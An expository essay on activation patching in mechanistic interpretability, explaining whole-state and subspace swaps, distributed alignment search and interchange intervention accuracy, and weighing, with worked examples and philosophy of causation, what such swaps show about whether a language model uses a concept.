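# When activation swaps show that a model uses a concept

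## How an activation swap works and what is inferred from it

In an activation swap, a researcher runs a neural network on one input, replaces part of its internal state with the values that part had on another input, and records the effect on the output. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Researchers also call it activation patching, an interchange intervention or causal tracing, and often use it to argue that a model uses a particular concept. For example, if a state copied from a sentence about France makes a language model answer "Paris" to a question about Germany's capital, the copied state seems to encode the country, and the model seems to rely on that information.

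*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers in a sense already know every low-level causal fact about a network, because they have all its weights and can replay all its arithmetic. But they lack an account in terms a person can follow. An activation swap is an experiment that tries to link some of the network's activations to a concept such as "country".

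### Layers, positions and directions

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. "The capital of France is" comes to about five tokens, so there are five lists, one at each position. The model passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention component brings information to a position from that position and the earlier ones, and then a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms what has arrived there. Neither component overwrites the list. Each adds its result to it, which *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) writes, in effect, as

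layer output = layer input + attention + MLP

Because each layer only adds to the list at a position, researchers picture that list as a stream, called the residual stream, which layers read from and write to. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's most likely next token. The list at one layer and one position is called an activation, or internal state.

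Such a state is a long list of numbers. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model used in the experiments in *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026), it has 896. Single numbers in a network usually vary with several unrelated things, so one number is unlikely to stand for the country alone. A concept may instead lie along a direction, which is a fixed set of weights, one for each number in the state. The weighted sum of the numbers is the state's value along that direction. Two directions can use the same 896 numbers and carry different information. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that such directions are enough to describe what a network represents. Geiger and colleagues think it may be too restrictive, and cite small recurrent networks in which no set of directions picks out the stored sequences. A swap that copies only the part of a state along chosen directions assumes that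 the concept being tested lies along them, which a swap of the whole state does not require.

### One swap, step by step

Millière and Buckner's *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* explains the procedure with two prompts about capitals. One prompt, the source input, supplies the replacement values. The model runs on the other, the base input, during the swap.

1. Run the model on the source input, "The capital of France is". It answers "Paris". Store its states.
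2. Run it on the base input, "The capital of Germany is". It answers "Berlin".
3. Run it on the base input again, but stop at a chosen place, say the position of the country's name in a middle layer. Overwrite the state there with the stored state from the France run, and let the remaining layers compute as usual.
4. Read the output. If the model now answers "Paris", the swap has changed the answer.

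The prompt in the third run still contains the word "Germany", and the states in lower layers and at other positions in the swapped layer are still those of the Germany run, so the change to "Paris" came from the one list of numbers that was swapped in. Researchers often use a finer measure than the top answer, such as the change in the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Berlin", and they repeat the swap across layers, positions and many pairs of prompts.

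*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, gives the usual interpretation of a swap's result. If the output shifts towards the source's answer, the swapped state was causally sufficient for that answer in the context of the base input. If the output doesn't change, the relevant information was elsewhere.

When a swap changes the output, it has transferred something the model uses, but the change alone doesn't identify what, because the same operation can transfer quite different things. *Look Before You Leap* (2023) reports swapping the whole state from a source prompt into a base prompt, one layer at a time, where each prompt contained a context and a request about it. Swaps in early layers had no effect. Swaps in late layers (after layer 27 in Pythia-2.8b) made the model give the source's answer. Swaps in middle layers made the model answer the source's request about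 the base's context. For example, if the source asked for a city and the base asked for a name, the model would give the city in the base's story. All the models in the study had this middle range, somewhere between 40% and 80% of their depth. A researcher who tested only late layers would have seen the source's answer appear, which is consistent with many explanations of what the swap transferred.

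In the extreme case, the two prompts have the same length and the researcher swaps the states at all positions of one layer. Everything above that layer then receives exactly what it received in the source run, so the output must be the source's output, as Tanyel and Ayvaz note. The model will answer "Paris" whatever concepts it has.

### Swapping part of a state

The swap described so far is a whole-state swap: it copies the entire list at the chosen place, and nobody has to decide which numbers matter. A subspace swap copies only the part of the state that lies along chosen directions. In the notation of Tanyel and Ayvaz it replaces the base state by

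h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b)

Here h_b is the state in the base run, and h_s is the state at the same place in the source run. The columns of P are the chosen directions, each of length one and all perpendicular to one another. Pᵀ is P with its rows and columns exchanged. Multiplying h_s − h_b by Pᵀ gives how far the source lies from the base along each chosen direction. Multiplying the result by P turns those numbers back into a list as long as the state. Adding that list to h_b produces a state that matches the source along the chosen directions and the base in all directions perpendicular to them. If P has as many directions as the state has numbers, multiplying by PPᵀ changes nothing, so the formula reduces to h_s and the whole state is swapped.

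The choice of directions matters even in a tiny network. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that takes two inputs, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and answers whether both are true. Its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees to produce an internal state of two numbers, each a blend of both inputs. The network adds the two numbers, subtracts 1.8, and answers "true" if the result is above zero.

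With (false, true) as the base, the state is (−0.34, 0.94), the result is −1.2, and the answer is "false". With (true, true) as the source, the state is (0.60, 1.28), the result is 0.08, and the answer is "true". Copying the first number in the state from the source into the base run changes the state to (0.60, 0.94) and the result to −0.26, but the answer stays "false". It should have become "true" if that number stood for the first input. Swapping along the direction (0.94, 0.34), which undoes the rotation, does change the answer to "true".

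With (true, false) as the source, a whole-state swap brings over both inputs, and the network outputs "false", as it does on the source. A swap along this direction brings over only the first input and leaves the second as it was in the base, so the network outputs "true", which it did not do on either the base or the source alone. Subspace swaps are attractive because they could move one concept and leave the rest of the state in place.

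### What the output should have been

Researchers judge the result of a swap against a prediction from a high-level causal model, which is a small diagram of variables with a rule for computing each from the ones before it. The hypothesis is that the network implements this model. The Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it adds the first two to get an intermediate sum, then adds the third. On the base input 1, 3, 5, the intermediate sum is 4 and the answer is 9. On the source input 4, 5, 6, the intermediate sum is 9 and the answer is 15. If the intermediate sum in the base run is changed to 9, the answer should be 9 + 5 = 14. To test this, the researcher takes the state that supposedly holds the intermediate sum in the source run, swaps it into the base run, and checks whether the network outputs 14.

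This is better evidence than "Paris" because 14 is not the answer to either input, so copying the source wholesale could not produce it. But the network would also output 14 if the swapped state held the 4 and the 5 separately and later layers added them. In that case, the swap would have moved the two numbers rather than their sum.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the fraction of swaps after which the network's output matches the high-level causal model's prediction. The five swaps below are invented. Under the country hypothesis, the swapped state carries the country, so the model should answer the base's question about the source's country. Under a rival hypothesis, the state already carries the next word, so the model should give the source's answer.

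| Base input | Source input | Country hypothesis | Next-word hypothesis | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Germany is | The capital of France is | Paris | Paris | Paris |
| The capital of Japan is | The capital of Italy is | Rome | Rome | Rome |
| The capital of Egypt is | The capital of Peru is | Lima | Lima | Cairo |
| The language of Germany is | The capital of Italy is | Italian | Rome | Italian |
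| The capital of Spain is | The language of France is | Paris | French | French |

The output matches the country hypothesis in three of five swaps, so that hypothesis has an IIA of 3/5, or 0.6, and so does the next-word hypothesis. When both prompts ask for a capital, the two hypotheses make the same prediction, so testing more of those pairs would not help. Only pairs that mix capitals with languages can distinguish the hypotheses, and in this example half of those pairs match each one. IIA therefore depends on which pairs the researcher chose to test. It also depends on how easy it is to match a prediction by chance. If the only possible answers are true and false, and each is right half the time, guessing gives an IIA of 0.5.

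### Learning which directions to swap

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns which directions to swap, since nobody can try every set of directions in a space of 896 dimensions. The researcher fixes a place in the network, a high-level causal model and the number of directions, and starts with an arbitrary set of directions. For each pair of inputs, the high-level model supplies the output the swap should produce. The method performs the subspace swap, uses a cross-entropy loss to measure how little probability the network gave to that output, and adjusts the directions slightly to lower the loss. It repeats this over many pairs, changing only the directions and not the network's weights. IIA then measures how well the learned swap works.

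Their main test used a small network that receives four objects and outputs whether the first two have the same relation (equal or unequal) as the last two. One hypothesis was that the network computes, as intermediate steps, whether each pair is equal. DAS found directions in the first layer that gave this hypothesis an IIA of 1.00, while the best result from a search over groups of individual neurons was 0.60. A rival hypothesis, that the network only carries forward the identity of the first object, stayed near 0.5 in the same layer, which is chance. These scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the training pairs, but that is unlikely to explain the gap between 1.00 and 0.5.

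The second test, on an older language model called BERT, gave a less clear result. BERT had to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word, as "a man in a car" follows from "a man in a taxi". DAS found a part of the state that behaved in every swap as if it held the relation between the two words, with an IIA of 1.00. But Geiger and colleagues could split that part almost perfectly (0.97 to 0.98) into two pieces, one for the identity of each word. They concluded that the apparent representation of entailment was a pair of word identities, stored side by side like the 4 and the 5 in the earlier example.

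DAS trains its directions to produce the predicted output, so a good score is partly a result of that training, a worry that doesn't arise when copying a whole state. Learned swaps also often change the output more than copying the whole state at the same place does.

### The argument from a swap to a concept

Benchmarks rank methods by how strongly or how often their swaps produce the predicted output. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's description of the practice, a larger change counts as stronger evidence that the swapped part carries the concept. This inference has four premises.

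1. The swap gives the concept the value it has on the source input.
2. The swap changes nothing else that bears on the output.
3. The output responds through mechanisms that also run on ordinary inputs.
4. The output changes as the concept hypothesis predicts, and not as rival hypotheses predict.

Therefore, the model uses the concept.

IIA directly tests little besides the first half of the fourth premise, because it compares an output with a prediction. The first three premises are about how the model produced the output, and a swap can produce "Paris" even if any one of them is false.

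The first premise holds only if the state represents the country and the swap sets it to "France", not to some mixture that happens to give the same answer. The second is close to the condition philosophers of causation place on a surgical intervention, which must affect the outcome only through the variable under test. A state from a sentence about France may also carry "French", "in Europe" and "the answer begins with P". If any of these helps to produce "Paris", the effect will be wrongly attributed to the country alone.

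In a swap, the researcher copies values that the network itself computed. This is an advantage over steering, in which the researcher adds a vector of their own choosing to the state. Geiger and colleagues observe in *Causal Abstraction* that steering can change parts of a state that have the same value for every possible input, while swapping those parts would do nothing. But copying values the network computed doesn't automatically secure the third premise. A subspace swap combines part of one state with the rest of another, and the network may never produce that combination on any input. Even a whole-state swap at one position puts a state from a France run among states from a Germany run. Whether the layers above then work as they ordinarily do depends on the particular network.

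The word "uses" in the conclusion is also ambiguous. It could mean only that the output depends on the state, or that the state represents the country. On most philosophical accounts, representation requires more than dependence, including that the model could get the country wrong.

### Why a probe cannot support the conclusion

An older and less demanding method looks for a concept in a network without intervening. A researcher trains a separate classifier, called a probe, on stored states to predict some feature of the input, such as the country or the grammatical number of a noun. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write that probes were most popular between 2016 and 2019, when they revealed many kinds of information in network states. A probe can establish only that the information is present. Millière and Buckner compare probing to throwing block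 letters into a pond. A good enough instrument could recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. The third and fourth of the four premises concern how the output responds to a change inside the network, so they don't apply to a probe, which makes no such change.

Experiments also show that information can be present in a model without being used. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines trials on which a model gave the wrong answer and trains a probe on its final-layer states. In one condition, the probe recovered the right answer 73.9% of the time, about 37 times chance. Earlier work by Elazar and colleagues, summarised in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removed the information that probes had found and measured the damage to the model's behaviour. A probe's performance did not reliably indicate how much the model's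 task depended on the information.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, ran probes and swaps on the same network, an image model trained to count black shapes on a grid. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from the activations of patches that contained shapes with over 90% accuracy, yet swapping those activations no longer affected the answer. The swapped state still contained the count, but the network no longer used it. This is also evidence against the usual inference that the information must be elsewhere when a swap leaves the output unchanged.

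In the middle layers the result was the reverse. Probes read the count poorly from the same patches, but copying one shape's state from an image with two shapes into an image with one, at a place where that shape already was, changed the answer from 1 to 2. When the source image had three shapes and the base image only one of them, the same kind of swap raised the answer from 1 to 2 and never to 3. Both swaps affected the counting and moved the answer toward the source's count. The first result alone would suggest that the state carries that count, but such a state would have made the network answer 3 in the second swap.

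## What it takes for a model to use a concept

Each sense of the claim that a model "uses" a concept needs different evidence. Take the state at the word "Germany" in "The capital of Germany is", and the hypothesis that this state carries the country. At least four claims about the state are worth separating:

1. Information: anyone who knew the state could guess the country better than without it.
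2. Effect: changing the state changes the model's output.
3. Dependence: on ordinary inputs, the model gives the answers it does partly because this state differs from one country to another.
4. Generality: the state plays the same role when the task, wording or format changes, for instance in a question about Germany's language or in a multiple-choice quiz.

Claims further down the list are harder to establish, but a later claim doesn't always imply the earlier ones. A state can have an effect without carrying any information, though dependence requires both an effect and information. An argument that a swap shows the model uses a concept must establish at least dependence, because one of its premises is that the output responds through mechanisms that also run on ordinary inputs. A successful swap by itself establishes only an effect.

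### Harding's three criteria

Philosophers of cognitive science have long debated when an internal state represents something. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns conditions that many of them accept into tests for language models. On her account, a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and such a pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. She offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a strict definition.

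The pattern here is the whole set of states that the network produces at one place across the inputs of a task. One state on its own is uninformative, just as a single thermometer reading is to someone who has never seen another. The standard measure is mutual information:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Z is the property and h is the state. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before observing the state, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty after. With two equally likely countries, H(Z) is one bit. The mutual information is one bit if the state determines the country, and zero if the state is the same for both countries. In practice, Harding accepts a probe that predicts the property on unseen inputs as evidence that the state carries information about it.

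In her test for use, the researcher alters the state so that suitable probes predict the property with less certainty, while probes for other properties give the same predictions as before. If the model uses the property, its output should then get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the researcher removes the information about singular and plural, the two words should move towards 50% each. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, the output has changed, and may well be worse, but the model still distinguishes singular from plural. This result would show that the intervention had an effect, but not that the model used grammatical number.

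Misrepresentation matters to Harding because an explanation of a model's successes should also help to explain its failures. In her hypothetical example, BERT wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that BERT has represented "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher changes BERT's internal state so that probes identify "waltzes" as a noun, leaves the other information in the state unchanged, and checks whether BERT now rates the sentence as more acceptable.

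An activation swap could serve the same purpose. Suppose a model reads a guide to the Caucasus ending "The capital of Georgia is" and answers "Atlanta". A researcher could replace the model's state with one from a sentence in which it correctly treats Georgia as a country. If the answer becomes "Tbilisi" and the swap has changed nothing else important, the original state probably misrepresented which Georgia the guide was about. Most swap experiments instead start with a correct answer and make it wrong.

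Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, rejects the misrepresentation criterion. A driver who reads an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, and a driver whose map is wrong about everything except the highways will do fine on the highways. So a driver's success or failure doesn't always depend on whether the map is accurate. That is right, but it doesn't refute a criterion that requires only that a representation could be wrong. Both maps meet that criterion, since either could show a street in the wrong place.

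### What interventions add to probes

Millière and Buckner adopt Harding's criteria. They argue that probes cannot provide evidence that a model uses information, and that this evidence has to come from interventions on the states that encode the information. The resulting changes in behaviour should fit the hypothesis about what the states represent, and disturbing the network should not be enough on its own to explain them.

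One example is Othello-GPT, a small network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or the board. Probes could recover the position of the pieces from the network's activations. When the researchers altered those activations to encode a different position, the network's predicted moves changed to fit it. This would be unlikely if the intervention had simply damaged the network.

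Belinda Li and colleagues gave a language model two stories about beakers of liquid. In one, somebody emptied the first beaker, and in the other, somebody emptied the second. The researchers combined states from the two runs to represent both beakers as empty, which neither story had described. The model's continuations fitted two empty beakers more often than they did with the states from either story alone, though not every time. The same procedure failed on a similar network with random weights, which is evidence that the intervention did not produce the whole effect.

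These experiments establish more than a probe could, but they don't by themselves show that the model relies on the state in ordinary use. An intervention shows what the output would be if the state were different. Even in Othello-GPT, whether the model relies on the state can vary from one input to the next. According to Yetman, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game the network often computes its next move before it computes the board. Almost every empty square is a legal move by then, so the network doesn't need the board to choose a move.

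Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a state that contributes to an answer. Removing the state may change nothing because another part of the network would have produced the same answer. Yetman compares this to a house that burns down from a simultaneous grease fire and lightning strike, either of which would have been enough. Researchers can rerun a network as often as they like, so they can remove each cause separately and then both together.

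### A direction that never varies

Suppose one number in a model's state is 0 on every prompt about a capital, and later layers add ten times this number to the logit of "Paris". If a researcher sets the number to 1, the model may answer "Paris" for Germany, Japan and Egypt. The number strongly affects the answer, but it carries no information about the country, because it is the same for every country. It also fails the use criterion, because the model has no information about the country to use. Harding distinguishes a state that misrepresents a property from one that doesn't represent it at all, and this number doesn't represent the country at all, even when the model makes a mistake.

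This number doesn't vary, so swapping it alone would change nothing. But swapping along a direction that mixes it with a number that varies can give it a new value, which may flip the answer.

Whether a direction varies also depends on which inputs the researcher tries. A direction that tracks a text's language would stay constant across a thousand English prompts and change at the first French one. A researcher who finds a constant direction should therefore try a wider range of inputs before concluding that it represents nothing.

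### Function vectors and concept vectors

A direction can also pass the tests in one prompt format and fail them in another. The best evidence for this comes from in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a model can answer "dirty".

Each layer's attention component has many heads, which work in parallel and each add an output to the state. Todd and colleagues showed in 2024 that a few of these heads carry much of the information about the task. They summed these heads' outputs on prompts with examples and called the result a function vector. According to *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), adding this vector to the state on an unrelated prompt makes the model perform the task there. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era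 of In-Context Learning* (2026) describes function vectors as robust across variations of the prompt, which makes the vector for opposites a candidate for the model's concept of an opposite.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested that interpretation. They used seven relations between words, including opposites, synonyms, cause and effect, and singular and plural. Each relation appeared in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. They wrote 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, or 1,050 in total, and ran them on Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion).

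They ranked the attention heads of each model in two ways. For the causal ranking, they averaged a head's output over intact prompts and patched this average into a run on a scrambled prompt, such as "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →". A head's score was the resulting increase in the probability of the right answer, "dirty". For the stability ranking, they compared a head's outputs on every pair of prompts. A head scored highly if its outputs were similar for prompts that shared a relation, even when their formats differed. They took the function vectors from the top heads in the causal ranking and what they call concept vectors from the top heads in the stability ranking.

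In all four models, the two rankings shared none of their top five heads and at most four of their top twenty. The rankings were still somewhat related. In the smaller Llama, they shared 28 of their top 100 heads, while two random sets of 100 from the model's 1,024 heads would share about ten.

The vectors also differed in what they encoded. In the larger Llama, function vectors clustered by format, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 within a cluster (1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle). Even for the same relation, a function vector from open-ended prompts was nearly at a right angle to one from multiple-choice prompts. Concept vectors clustered by relation, though they kept some trace of the format.

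To see how each vector changes an answer, Opiełka and colleagues wrote ambiguous prompts with three examples of one relation followed by two English-to-French translations. For one prompt ending in "salty", the larger Llama gave a probability of 49% to the start of the French "salé" and 2% to the opposite, "sweet". The researchers then added vectors for the relation "opposite". The table shows the largest increases in probability, in percentage points.

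| Prompts that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 (starts of French words) | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice, English | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The function vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly made the model open a bracket, as if to choose option (a) or (b). This is only one prompt, but the general pattern was similar. Function vectors usually had the larger effect when the formats matched, and concept vectors were more consistent when they didn't. In the larger models, function vectors from Spanish prompts pushed answers towards French almost as strongly as those from French prompts, probably because they partly carried a general signal for a foreign language.

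### What to call a vector that works

If a researcher had tested only multiple-choice (MC) prompts and found a vector with a strong effect, "the concept of an opposite" would have been too broad a name for it. Opiełka and colleagues describe the content of such a vector as closer to "antonym in MC format".

The same function-vector heads can matter in several formats even though their outputs point in different directions. When the researchers patched heads from one format into another in the larger Llama, the heads with the most effect again included function-vector heads and no concept-vector heads. Patching a head from French prompts into English ones raised the probability of the right answer by as much as 0.41, and patching from multiple-choice prompts into open-ended English ones raised it by up to 0.23. From open-ended to multiple-choice prompts, the largest increase was only 0.02.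 Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the internal component that carries it, from its content, which is what it stands for. In those terms, the function-vector heads are a partly shared vehicle whose content includes the format.

Concept vectors look more like concepts than function vectors do, but the patching experiments found no sign that the models rely on them. They could influence a model's answer when the prompt already contained examples of the relation, but did very little when it contained none. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept-vector heads may detect a relation which the function-vector heads then carry out, or that they may be a backup that normally makes no difference. Patching one head at a time could miss a backup, because the other heads can produce the answer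 without it. The stability ranking could also have missed a head that encodes only opposites, because it was designed to find heads that encode all seven relations at once.

An older study, *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022), found a similar split when it tested networks against criteria from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of what concepts have to be. The networks met several of the criteria but failed those related to causality. To say that a model uses its concept of an opposite, a researcher needs evidence that the same component both stably represents the concept and drives the output, since a component may do one without the other.

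### Is one task enough?

Harding treats representation as relative to a task, partly for practical reasons. Researchers collect a model's states while it performs a particular task, and they want to explain its successes and failures at that task. Fixing the task gives claims about representation a definite test, and it lets researchers avoid the larger dispute over whether language models' states have meaning independently of human interpretation. On this view, a function vector from multiple-choice prompts could represent the relation "opposite" in multiple-choice questions if it met the three criteria on those questions.

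There is also evidence that a component's role can change with the task. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) identified a group of heads in the model Pythia-410M that worked against the correct answer on one task, and also did so when the model had to name a country's capital. But on prompts about opposites, switching the group off lowered the correct answer's logit by 1.56. The heads had been supporting the correct answer there, so a label based on the original task would have been wrong.

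Yetman argues that making representation relative to a task gives up too much of what representations are supposed to explain. A map of Toronto explains how someone can get from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, and also how they can get between any other two points in the city. If the "map" helped with only one route, a memorised list of turns would explain the behaviour just as well. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, likewise hold that a concept connects the diverse ways a thing can appear. Their example is a feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. It responds to the Golden Gate Bridge across descriptions, languages and pictures, and responds most strongly only to that bridge. When the researchers amplified it, the model gave "The Golden Gate Bridge itself" as its answer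 to a question about the most calorific food at McDonald's.

The range of inputs is good evidence that the feature detects something general. The amplification is weaker evidence that the model uses the feature. Yetman puts the increase at ten times the original activation, so the experiment shows an effect at an extreme value but does not show how much the model depends on the feature at ordinary values.

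A representation can be general without working everywhere, as Yetman accepts, because some conditions are not a fair test of it. Both views therefore allow that a representation works within some range of conditions, but they disagree about how wide that range must be. A narrow range is enough to explain how a model answers a particular kind of question, but not to predict from the label "opposite" what a vector will do in a new format, where it may produce only an opening bracket.

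## Surgical and fat-handed interventions

When we conclude from an activation swap that a model uses a concept, we assume that the swap changes nothing else that affects the output. Experiments in every science rely on a similar assumption, and philosophers of science have worked out in some detail what it requires. Much of their work builds on the interventionist theory of causation, which James Woodward set out in his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*. Roughly, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while everything off the path from X to Y stays the same. This definition depends heavily on what counts as an intervention.

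### Woodward's four conditions

In *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, Baumgartner and Gebharter quote Woodward's four-condition definition of an intervention. Scheines's *The Similarity of Causal Inference in Experimental and Non-Experimental Studies* describes a drug trial that can illustrate the conditions. To find out whether St John's wort relieves depression, a researcher flips a coin for each participant, who gets the herb on heads and a placebo on tails. X is the treatment, Y is the depression, and the coin flip is the intervention.

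1. The intervention causes X. The coin has to make a difference to what people swallow. If the participants throw their pills away, the researcher hasn't intervened on anything.
2. The intervention acts as a switch for X's other causes, so that they no longer affect X. Normally a taste for alternative medicine influences whether someone takes St John's wort, but in the trial only the coin should. The condition fails if people on the placebo go out and buy the herb.
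3. Every causal path from the intervention to Y goes through X. Eronen and Bringmann (2021), in *The Theory Crisis in Psychology*, give the example of a pill with other ingredients that affect recovery. If the herbal pills also contained caffeine, an improvement in mood might have nothing to do with the herb.
4. The intervention is statistically independent of any cause of Y that acts by a route outside X. Age may affect recovery, for example. A doctor who chose the treatments might give the herb mostly to younger patients, whereas a coin flip has no connection with age.

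An intervention that meets these conditions is surgical with respect to X and Y. Woodward summarizes the conditions in *Reflections on Some Strategies for Causal Inference in Psychiatry* by saying that any change in the effect should occur "through" the cause and not in some other way.

The theory doesn't require randomisation. Woodward points out that Michael Faraday didn't randomise anything when he moved a conductor through a magnetic field and induced a current. Randomisation helps in medicine and the behavioural sciences, where people often differ in many ways that might affect the result. An activation swap is more like Faraday's experiment, because the researcher can run the same network on the same prompt with and without the swap, changing nothing else.

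Some useful interventions don't meet the switch condition. Eberhardt and Scheines, in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, call an intervention soft if it shifts a variable but the variable's usual causes still affect it. Giving people an extra $10,000 a year is soft, because their total income still depends on their education and their parents' income. Assigning incomes at random would be a hard intervention, because those factors would no longer affect income. Steering is soft because the researcher adds a vector to a state that the prompt still influences. A swap is hard because the researcher overwrites part of the state, and the base prompt no longer influences that part.

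### The hand that knocks over other pieces

An intervention that breaks the third condition is called fat-handed. Scheines credits the term to Kevin Kelly in a footnote to his 2005 paper, and compares such an intervention to reaching for one chess piece and knocking over others because of a fat hand. Woodward was using the term by 2008. Krickel quotes a definition in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, on which an intervention is fat-handed if it changes not only X and whatever lies between X and Y, but also something off that route that affects Y. An intervention can therefore have any number of side effects and still be surgical, provided that Y doesn't depend on any of them.

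Scheines thinks some fat-handed experiments can be rescued. Suppose participants who get the herb also see a nurse more often, and these visits improve their mood. A researcher who recorded the visits can compare participants who had the same number. But if the intervention affects mood directly, with no intermediate variable to record, the flaw is "fatal to causal inference".

Neural network researchers are unusually well placed to make this kind of repair because they can record every activation in the network and restore any of them to its original value after a swap. But they often don't know which ones they need to restore.

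### Why interventions on the mind are usually fat-handed

Eronen (2018), in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, argued that psychologists face this problem almost whenever they try to show that one mental state causes another. They can't change a thought or a feeling directly, so they use instructions, tasks or other stimuli, which are seldom precise enough to change only one thing. Eronen and Bringmann give the example of a feeling of loss of control, which nobody can currently induce without also changing motivation, attention or anxiety. Psychologists also have to measure mental states indirectly, through questionnaires and behaviour, so they can't easily check what an intervention changed.

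They apply the argument to research on ego depletion, the hypothesis that self-control draws on a limited resource. In a typical experiment, participants resist a plate of cookies and then work on a difficult puzzle. If they do badly on the puzzle, it may be because they have used up their self-control. But resisting the cookies could also have made them angry or less motivated, and either could make them worse at puzzles.

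Eronen adds that psychological interventions tend to be soft. According to Eberhardt and Scheines, the philosopher John Campbell similarly argues that an experimenter can make someone believe something, but that the new belief will still depend on the person's earlier beliefs and experiences. If it didn't, one might doubt that this was still the same person.

Eronen and Bringmann don't object to experiments that change an external stimulus and measure its psychological effect. A similar experiment on a language model replaces "Germany" with "France" in the prompt. This shows that the word affects the answer, but not through which internal variable.

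Neither of Eronen's main reasons applies directly to a swap, because the researcher can set and read back the chosen numbers exactly. But the hypothesis being tested is about a country, so whether the swap is surgical depends on whether the researcher takes X to be the country or the numbers.

If X is the set of chosen numbers, an activation swap meets all four of Woodward's conditions. Overwriting the numbers changes them, and they no longer depend on the layers below. The researcher changes nothing else, so any effect on the output must go through these numbers, and no other cause of the output differs between the runs. The same swap may be fat-handed if X is the country, because the numbers may also carry other information. Researchers have to measure how often swaps have such side effects.

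### An example with two numbers

Suppose a state consists of two numbers, c and r, where c records the country and r records the word to say next. On every ordinary input, both are −1 when the prompt is about Germany and 1 when it is about France. The later layers use only r, and the model answers "Berlin" if r is negative and "Paris" if it is positive. A researcher who knows none of this wants to find out whether the model uses c.

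The base state is (−1, −1) and the source state is (1, 1). The researcher first swaps along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71). The source lies 2.83 units from the base in this direction, so the swap adds 2.83 times (0.71, 0.71), or (2, 2), to the base. The result is (1, 1), and the answer flips to "Paris".

Swapping c alone gives (1, −1), and the answer stays "Berlin" because r hasn't changed. Swapping r alone gives (−1, 1) and changes the answer to "Paris". The table compares these results with those that different later layers would produce.

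| Swap | New state | Model reads only r (the truth) | Model reads only c | Model needs both to be positive | Model needs either to be positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the diagonal | (1, 1) | Paris | Paris | Paris | Paris |
| c alone | (1, −1) | Berlin | Paris | Berlin | Paris |
| r alone | (−1, 1) | Paris | Berlin | Berlin | Paris |

The diagonal swap produces "Paris" in all four cases, so its success is not evidence that the model reads c rather than r. Repeating it on more prompts would not help, because c and r agree on those too. Separating the hypotheses requires both of the other swaps, but these put the network in the states (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which no ordinary input produces.

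A successful swap doesn't pin down the direction either. If a direction makes an angle θ with the c axis, swapping along it changes r to

r = sin 2θ − cos 2θ

This is positive for every angle between 22.5 and 112.5 degrees, which is exactly half of all directions in the plane. A direction 30 degrees from the c axis is closer to c than to r, but swapping along it still produces "Paris".

The diagonal swap is fat-handed with respect to c because it also changes r, which affects the answer by a route that doesn't go through c. The same swap is surgical with respect to r. It changes c as well, but c has no effect on the answer, so this is a harmless side effect under Woodward's definition. A researcher could also describe the state by the average of the two numbers and their difference. The diagonal swap changes the average from −1 to 1 and leaves the difference at 0, so it is surgical with respect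 to the average too.

All three verdicts are correct. But to know that the swap is fat-handed with respect to c and surgical with respect to r, the researcher must already know that the model uses r and not c, which is what the swap was meant to test. The average is a valid variable, but finding that it controls the answer gives a researcher no reason to call it "the country" rather than "the next word".

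### Can anyone change a concept without changing its activations?

In the example, the researcher could change c and leave r alone. But changing a concept, for example from "Germany" to "France", requires a change in at least some of the activations that realise it, meaning those whose values make the state stand for one country rather than another. Philosophers say that the concept supervenes on the activations. Once a researcher has fixed an alignment map, which specifies the part of the state that stands for the country, this is true by construction, because the map computes the country from the activations.

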